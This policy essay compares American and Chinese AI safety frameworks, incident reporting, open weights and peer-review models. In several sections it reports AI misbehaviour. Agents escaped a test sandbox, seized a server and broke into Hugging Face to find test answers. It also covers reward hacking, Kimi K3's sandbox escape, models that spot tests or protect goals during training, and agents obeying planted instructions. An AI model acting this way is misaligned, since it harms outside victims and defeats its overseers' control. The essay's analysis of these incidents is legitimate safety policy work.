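Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about how they manage risk than any Chinese AI company does. But Meta and xAI, which hire from the same American laboratories and universities, are closer to the Chinese firms in how much they publish. Isolation from foreign engineers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

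### Risk tolerance

Outsiders can't see directly how much risk an AI company accepts. They usually start with its safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence up to June 2026 on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The French firm Mistral came last. The other eight did as follows, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and an F nothing:

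| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
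| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average falls to 0.99, so most of the gap comes from three companies. Market position may explain part of this. The leaders' models reach dangerous abilities first, and a company several months behind can wait to see what the leaders find. The leaders also sell to large businesses that ask about safety.

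Regulation probably explains the pattern in the Chinese companies' grades, because they may test mainly for what their regulators check. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that covers matters such as safety benchmarks, privacy and the marking of AI-generated content. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on a Shanghai AI conference, describes Chinese laboratories as generally treating safety as a matter of compliance. It adds that Chinese regulators focus on whether AI output breaks the state's content rules, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

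Several people told the Asia Society that American chip controls also make Chinese models less safe, because laboratories short of computing power have less of it for testing. This is plausible for large test programmes. In Lawfare, two visitors to China report that practically every researcher they met complained about scarce chips. But writing a safety framework takes no chips, and none of the three Chinese companies had published one. xAI also did not get good grades, though it owns some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

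Chinese companies also know what foreign frameworks look like, so their engineers are not simply cut off. In December 2024, 17 of these companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which closely follow the commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. The signatories promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) and to share the results publicly. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments have not fulfilled them.

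The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a firm that tested thoroughly in private would score badly. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire, and answering it counts towards the grade. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain, and the other, Yi Zeng, works in China. These flaws probably widen the gap, but they are unlikely to have created it, because the frameworks really are missing.

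Safety frameworks are also only promises, and American companies have been weakening theirs. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now say they would pause only if competitors did too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary commitments eroding before governments have replaced them.

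Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI judged in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks that same month because of the model's hacking ability. Both companies accepted a delay, although the public could not yet use OpenAI's model at all.

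### Who tests in China

State-backed institutes do most AI testing in China. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. According to *ChinAI #351*, an American newsletter that translates Chinese documents, CAICT put one model in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, leaving two that did worse. CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so customers could not tell which models to avoid. Each company presumably learned its own results but could learn little from the others'. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to cover severe risks from the most capable models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

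China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its founding as a pivotal moment for Chinese AI governance but also predicts substantial difficulties at home. The association gives foreign researchers someone to talk to, but it has no regulatory power over Chinese companies and cannot make Alibaba publish a framework.

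Chinese officials now share more of American laboratories' concerns about AI. The second version of China's national AI safety framework, a guidance document, covered catastrophic risks and open models much more fully than the first (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The third version, of September 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

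None of this has persuaded Beijing to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump also denounced efforts to constrain AI. The two governments, then, accept the same risk largely because each fears falling behind the other.

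### Public reports and private ones

The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and reported that 60 per cent of the American firms, and none of the Chinese firms, published detailed information on new risks involving their products.

The published summary has no list of the 30 companies and no account of how the reviewers chose them. It doesn't give the split between countries either. If half the companies were American, 60 per cent would be nine out of 15. Suppose that nationality made no difference, and that nine of the 30 companies happened to publish such reports. The chance that all nine would be American is the number of ways to pick nine from 15, divided by the number of ways to pick nine from 30:

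5,005 ÷ 14,307,150 ≈ 0.00035, or about one in 2,900.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may still be unfair. The reviewers may have compared large American firms with small Chinese ones, and they counted only public reports. The American Security Project also ran the review as part of a campaign for the United States to win the AI race, so it had a reason to look for a contrast.

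The main finding is nevertheless believable, because a less partisan source supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Chinese rules that require companies to report incidents to the state, often quickly. American companies, by contrast, published reports on the misuse of their products voluntarily. The two systems therefore serve different readers, and a count of zero public reports doesn't show how much Chinese companies tell their regulators.

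### What the law requires

American states have begun to require reports too. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Physical harm or worse, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | The state's emergency office |
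| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | The state |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content or misuse of the service | "Promptly" | The authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Network incidents above a set size | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure | Regulators and police |

China's reporting deadlines for critical infrastructure, described in Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025), are far shorter than California's. Chinese companies also have to report before anyone is hurt. But these duties concern forbidden content and damaged networks. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, with three types of incident and four levels of severity. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, even these guidelines do not explicitly address the most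 severe risks.

The American laws target those risks but don't require developers to report most of the events that would warn of them. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a poor way to collect precursors, because a developer has no duty to report an event until it has established how serious the event is.

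The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the legal text at CounselStack, so Californians cannot read them either. But the law does cover unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

### The Hugging Face break-in

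In July 2026 these laws met their first serious case. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, when agents built on them left their isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards:

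1. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and one team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test. The staff on call traced the cause and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 5 July a further alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut the server down and tightened some controls. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
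4. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
5. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also told the police.
6. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.
7. On 20 July, while following up a new alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face.
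8. On 21 July OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day or so of making the connection, and later published far more detail than any law required. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own similar incidents within days. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

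Before the break-in, OpenAI had two alerts and a compromised server, but it restarted the tests. The report says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time why the agents' communication with one another mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. As before Three Mile Island, staff had warnings and did too little about them, and national isolation played no part.

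A state official told a legislative hearing in August that California's emergency office had decided the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. It also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Public disclosure in the United States therefore depends partly on what companies, victims and journalists decide to reveal.

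OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had a commercial reason, because a company that has already disclosed an embarrassing event gains if the law makes its rivals disclose theirs.

China's aviation regulator punished failing to report a mistake more heavily than making one, while American law does nearly the opposite here. After the disclosures, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI for inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A developer that said nothing about a similar event with no outside victim would break no reporting rule and would probably never be sued. The suit may be justified, but because there is no penalty for silence,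 it gives other companies a reason not to report.

A comparable Chinese case is hard to find. In August 2026 the research firm Frontier Security revealed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment built by British government testers, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Moonshot was not the one to disclose this, but it was not running the test and might not have known. If a model escaped during a Chinese company's own testing, the regulator might hear of it, but foreign engineers probably would not.

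Isolation explains this gap better than it explains the gap in frameworks, though the barrier is in who receives the reports. American AI companies, like other American software firms, habitually publish threat reports because customers and the press reward them for it. Chinese companies report to the government because the law requires it, and a company that publicly admits a failure risks trouble with officials who would rather have heard first. Computing power has almost nothing to do with the gap, since writing an incident report takes very little of it.

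### Open weights and closed services

The clearest difference in design is that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while leading American ones mostly sell access to a service. A closed service is like a gas cooker that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out, because the company running it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads open weights runs the model without these protections and is responsible for using it safely.

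Either choice can make people less safe, as the break-in showed. American models had attacked Hugging Face, an American company. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

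Chinese developers argue that open weights help defenders, who can inspect and adapt the models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The argument has some merit, but attackers can adapt the models too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

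Scarce computing and market position explain this difference in openness better than any separate Chinese tradition. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Scientific American. It still planned to publish the weights within days, so that other firms could run the model on their own machines. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less by giving its model away. Publishing weights also helps a firm that is behind attract users, and a joint British and American government evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models, Lawfare reports. Mistral, in France, also publishes weights, and so did Meta when it was trying to catch up.

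The Chinese government has its own reasons to allow open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models show that China is not far behind, and they put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world. Officials could change their minds if a model's abilities alarmed them enough.

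A company that runs a model as a closed service can leave a dangerous skill in it and block requests that would use it, but a company that publishes a model openly has to weaken the skill itself. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

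The score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal reduced the gain by about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the published model on the removed material. But Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, using a method that a closed competitor would have had less need to try.

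### Rules on the service and rules on the model

Chinese rules mostly apply when a company offers AI to the public. Before launching a chatbot, the company has to register its algorithm with the national internet regulator and file the generative service with the provincial one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). The new American state laws apply to developers of very capable models, even if they have no customers.

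These filings therefore give less coverage to Chinese models that are used only inside the company or downloaded abroad. China has begun to regulate earlier steps, and rules of April 2026 require companies to have committees that review the ethics of their AI work, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But the Hugging Face break-in involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a system built around public services could easily miss a similar incident in China.

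Of the differences between American and Chinese AI, control of political content is the one most due to the state. Chinese services must avoid subjects that the authorities forbid, so companies train their models to avoid them. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a security threat because the same models spread abroad with the censorship partly built in. American models also refuse some requests, but mostly for reasons their makers chose. Because Chinese censorship comes from government requirements rather than engineers' isolation, more contact with foreign engineers would not end it.

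Content control could still affect safety by leaving staff less time to check for dangerous abilities. Staff may also come to think of safety as the absence of embarrassing output, which would be a change in safety culture. Chinese companies' strong grades for current harms and failing grades for risk assessment are consistent with this, but nobody has measured how the companies divide their staff between the two kinds of checking.

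### The same faults in both countries

American and Chinese AI models have so far mostly failed in the same ways. If isolation had shaped the technology as well as the rules, they should fail differently, as the RBMK and pressurised-water reactors did.

The most common fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. Developers train modern models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and automatic graders sometimes score a trick as a solution. According to OpenAI's report on the break-in, every current leading language model hacks rewards. In the test that led to the break-in, agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for another way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed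 with one another.

Chinese developers have the same problem. Concordia AI's newsletter describes how DeepSeek tries to reduce reward hacking in its agents. Kimi K3's escape also resembles the OpenAI case, although it was less serious. The model exploited a mistake in how testers had set up the environment, and according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), it did no direct harm.

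Models from both countries also reason about their own tests and training. They usually write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers can read. OpenAI found that late in training some of its models speculated so elaborately about what a grader would reward that researchers could not easily tell whether a model had concluded it was being tested. For example, a model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it would score best by obeying a dangerous instruction. OpenAI saw examples of this when it ran tests written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety laboratory.

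Apollo Research (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai occasionally considered, without prompting, how its behaviour during training would shape later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. American models also reason this way, according to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong forum essay that cites an Anthropic experiment.

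These similarities support the convergence explanation, and shared methods are probably the main reason for them. A model that learns from scores will learn whatever raises them, whoever trained it. Copying a rival's model could also pass on its faults. Models in both countries also learn from much the same internet text, which includes discussions of how AI training works, and this could give them the same faults. The published evidence cannot separate these causes.

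Similar failure modes can still occur at different rates. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Concordia AI's monitoring may be a better basis for comparison because it applies the same tests to models from 15 developers in several countries (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In May 2026 it found that protection against misuse was improving while protection against loss of control had stalled.

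The main difference may be what a company can do after it discovers a fault. Within about two weeks of the break-in, OpenAI had shut down its research prototype and locked away the weights. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, it could fix its own service and release a better version, but it could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

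## Whether peer review of the nuclear kind could work for AI

Engineers from one nuclear plant regularly spend weeks inside another, watching people work and privately reporting their concerns to its managers. AI companies don't do this for one another, even within the United States. Six conditions made peer review possible in the nuclear industry, and AI developers meet few of them fully.

| What helped nuclear peer review | Does it hold for AI in 2026? |
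|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts all the others | Partly, and less between countries |
| Nearly every operator joins | No, though the leading developers are few |
| Operators seldom compete for customers | No |
| Findings stay private | Possible, but the newest reviews are meant for publication |
| Everyone can measure safety in the same way | Not yet |
| A regulator stands behind the reviewers | Weakly in the United States, more firmly in China |

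*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, argues that they share a reputation much as American power companies did. Many experts expect the worst AI accidents to resemble Three Mile Island: rare, severe and heavily reported to a public that already distrusts the technology. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument a little, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI. But an AI company can present itself as the safe alternative and win customers from a rival in trouble. The shared reputation is even weaker between countries. American companies might expect an accident with a Chinese model to help them, and the Western nuclear industry reassured the public after Chernobyl by pointing to Soviet backwardness.

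Competition is a more serious obstacle. Most nuclear operators in 1989 sold electricity in areas that other members could not supply, so a visiting engineer could learn little that would hurt them commercially. Airlines compete and still accept a shared audit, but their maintenance records would not help a rival take their passengers. An AI developer's records of what went wrong in training are largely the same records that show how its training works, and those are its most valuable secrets.

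Getting everyone to join might be easier in AI than it was for WANO, the nuclear operators' association, because perhaps one or two dozen companies train the most capable models. But no association could enrol every firm that operates a model with open weights. A start-up that downloads a Chinese model, alters it and connects it to its customers' systems is operating it, much as a power company operates a reactor that someone else designed.

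Nuclear operators could also track the same measures everywhere, such as automatic shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. AI companies have no comparable measures, and a model may behave better than usual when its input looks like a test. Models also change much faster than reactors. WANO reviews a plant every four years, while a leading AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. A review of AI would therefore have to concentrate on a company's habits, which last longer than its models. AI would be easier to review in one respect, because American and Chinese models are built in similar ways and share faults such as reward hacking, whereas a reviewer from a pressurised-water plant had more to learn at an RBMK.

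American nuclear peer review also has a regulator and an insurer behind it. INPO, the American operators' institute, shares its ratings with a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, so each company helps pay for the others' accidents. AI companies have no such insurer, and no American agency has to approve a model before its release. Companies have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors, but this is only a pledge. China's regulators can stop a company from launching a chatbot, so they could insist on reviews.

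*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers are fairly optimistic about copying domestic nuclear safety regulation. One popular idea is to require developers to show in advance that a risk stays below a set threshold. Nuclear engineers can attempt this because they have failure rates for pumps and valves, but AI developers would first have to agree on what to measure.

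### The Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes

The Frontier Model Forum looks like a natural host for peer review. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance, and in March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new AI abilities, much as nuclear operators share information through WANO's event reports. But members decide for themselves what to tell one another, and nobody visits to check. The forum also lacks weaker companies such as xAI, which a group with a shared reputation would most want to help, and it has no Chinese members.

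Governments have their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but without China. Bucknall and colleagues describe a pilot exercise in which the institutes jointly tested models using software that two members had written, including Britain's Inspect. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is outside the network, has also used Inspect. The institutes test models but have no general right to examine how a company trains them or handles a warning.

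China does take part in a looser project, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The interim version, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States. It summarises published research, so Chinese and American experts could work on it without revealing anything about particular companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently come much closer to what a WANO team does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why some of them wanted to move into the companies' offices. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release, and this has three weaknesses:

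- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then.
- Safety depends on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings as much as on the model.
- A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right, since one of the two models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But Apollo also has an interest in this conclusion, because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator.

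METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried out part of this approach first. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, to assess how likely the AI agents working inside these companies were to act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. WANO gives outsiders no such assurance about its own reports.

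In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) attributes this to the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. The company can't publish everything because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

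In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because the outside investigators whom OpenAI admitted after the break-in had agreed not to judge how well the company had responded, which a WANO team would have asked about first.

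METR now works inside two rival companies. Its staff could notice that one company has solved a problem the other still has and, if their agreements allow it, pass the lesson on. This is the main benefit of sending the same reviewers to many nuclear plants. But METR's staff are professional evaluators, while a WANO reviewer of maintenance usually runs maintenance at a plant. Staff on loan from a competitor would know better which shortcuts people take under pressure, but neither company is likely to let them in.

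Funding is another unsettled question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would lose business if its evaluations frightened customers away. WANO also depends on fees from the members it reviews, but an AI company chooses its own evaluators.

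Evaluators inside a company may still miss a problem, or find one that nobody acts on. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at every plant, yet acid ate into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse for years. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, and an embedded evaluator might have done the same. But an evaluator who was alarmed could have told the public, or threatened to. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

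No Chinese company has announced a similar arrangement. METR could in principle work at Z.ai or Alibaba on the same terms, but Chinese officials would probably object to Americans reading the internal records of a leading AI company, and the American government might object to METR helping a Chinese one. Chinese companies would more easily accept evaluators from a domestic institute such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These evaluators would still come from outside the company, but the state would decide whether they could publish.

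### The American-Chinese channel

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the American side announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that the agreement appeared in no written statement.

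The incident channel resembles the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident more than it resembles peer review. It could help in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in if the victim were in one country and the agents' developer in the other, because a victim that did not know whose agents had attacked it might suspect a hostile government. But the two countries' domestic rules cover different events, so they would first have to agree on what to report. Otherwise they might send very few messages.

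| Candidate | What it does | Sees inside companies? | What the public learns | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members exchange warnings and write guidance | Only what members choose to share | Technical guidance | None |
| Network of government institutes | Tests models jointly and compares methods | Not as a rule | Some test results | None; China was not a founding member |
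| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Watch development and review decisions | Yes, within limits | Reports, with redactions | None |
| American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Lets governments explain policies and warn each other | No | Very little so far | Only through their government |

Official contacts of this kind are fragile. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre near Beijing for training in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2018. If the official AI dialogue also breaks down, private contacts between researchers may outlast it, as long as Chinese participants can get permission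 to travel.

### How rivals shared the locks on nuclear weapons

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines a harder case than power stations. He asked when the United States had helped other nuclear powers, including rivals, to keep their weapons from being stolen, fired without orders or set off by accident. Much of the story concerns the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming a weapon. He compared four cases:

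1. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union the basic idea of the PAL. One of them, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech in December 1962.
2. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on much more complicated problems of warhead safety and security.
3. In the same decade, the United States kept PAL technology from China.
4. After the attacks of September 2001, it helped Pakistan with guards, fences and equipment but withheld the locks.

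An early PAL was essentially a combination lock wired into the arming circuit. An American could explain the principle in a few minutes, and Soviet engineers, who understood their own bombs, could then design a version without help. Neither side had to see the other's weapons. Later devices sat deep inside the warhead, so advice on fitting one meant discussing how the warhead worked and passing on tacit knowledge, such as what tends to go wrong during assembly.

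American and Russian scientists could do this in the 1990s because they already knew one another from earlier work, such as measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Chinese and Pakistani scientists had no comparable history with the Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from this that contact now may make cooperation possible later, even if the early meetings achieve little.

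Four cases are too few to separate the effects of contact from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and the American government feared that Russian weapons would go missing. Relations with China were worse, and the decade ended with accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, and they might have refused to share them even after twenty years of joint research. Still, the difference between sharing an idea and sharing a device does not depend on politics, and it applies directly to AI.

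### Which AI methods resemble the simple lock

Bucknall and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, examined four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate. They asked whether cooperation could speed up AI in general, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness. They judged cooperation on protocols and ways of verifying claims less risky than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations.

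Protocols are the closest to the early PAL. A rule that staff should shut down a test when agents reach the internet without permission takes one sentence to explain and reveals nothing about a model. The same is true of a common definition of an incident. Much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of protocol, since staff saw alerts and did not know that they should stop. But protocols can cause political disputes, because governments and companies like to write standards that favour themselves.

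Tests for dangerous abilities resemble the later devices. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know a good deal about biological weapons and how to draw out the model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Testers found that this raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built similar instructions into some products. A rival who learned the testers' newest technique might use it to improve its own products.

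Verification carries little risk, but it is hard to do reliably. It means confirming a claim, for example that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. An inspector who checks that one number learns little about how the model works. The Open Skies Treaty limited inspectors in a similar way. Its members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. A reliable check on AI would require devices on the chips that neither side could tamper with, and engineers would have to understand each other's hardware to design them. In Ding's terms, the idea is simple but the device is complex. Engineers should probably be working together now if they hope to have such a device in ten years.

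| AI safety method | Can people share it as an idea? | What the details might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stopping a test, incident definitions | Yes | Very little |
| General test software | Yes, and Chinese testers already use it | Little, though somebody could tamper with it |
| Proof of how much computing a company used | The principle only | Chip designs and data-centre security |
| Tests for weapons-related abilities | The aim and broad approach only | Weapons knowledge and ways to improve a model |

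### "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes cooperation that requires neither trust nor a treaty. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own national security, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities. American researchers have longer experience testing for these abilities, and China has four years' experience registering and testing AI products.

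Sheehan's strongest argument is that each side will assume the other is neglecting safety if it hears nothing. American officials who know nothing about Chinese testing will suppose that there is none, and conclude that they cannot slow down either. In a conversation they can at least tell whether their counterparts understand a danger in detail. Sheehan does not ask either side to believe the other's promises. He would also refuse to trade safety measures for access to American chips, because a government that treated the measures as a concession would carry them out badly.

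This resembles what Soviet and Western operators gained from their first exchange visits, except that the operators saw each other's plants. Diplomats who listen to a well-prepared colleague may learn what the other government's best experts think, but companies may not change what they do.

### Binding international bodies

People who want binding rules think parallel efforts will fail when safety requires large sacrifices. A government that expects to lose a race by pausing may decide that pausing is against its interest. The US and Chinese governments both rejected calls to slow down in 2026. The nuclear examples also suggest that voluntary review has limits, since neither WANO nor the Convention on Nuclear Safety can force a member to repair anything.

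*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes international bodies modelled on the UN's nuclear agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with regulation at home. It deals with three objections:

- Critics say governments do not agree about the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. The reply is that leading governments already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of actual models can supply evidence where scientists still disagree.
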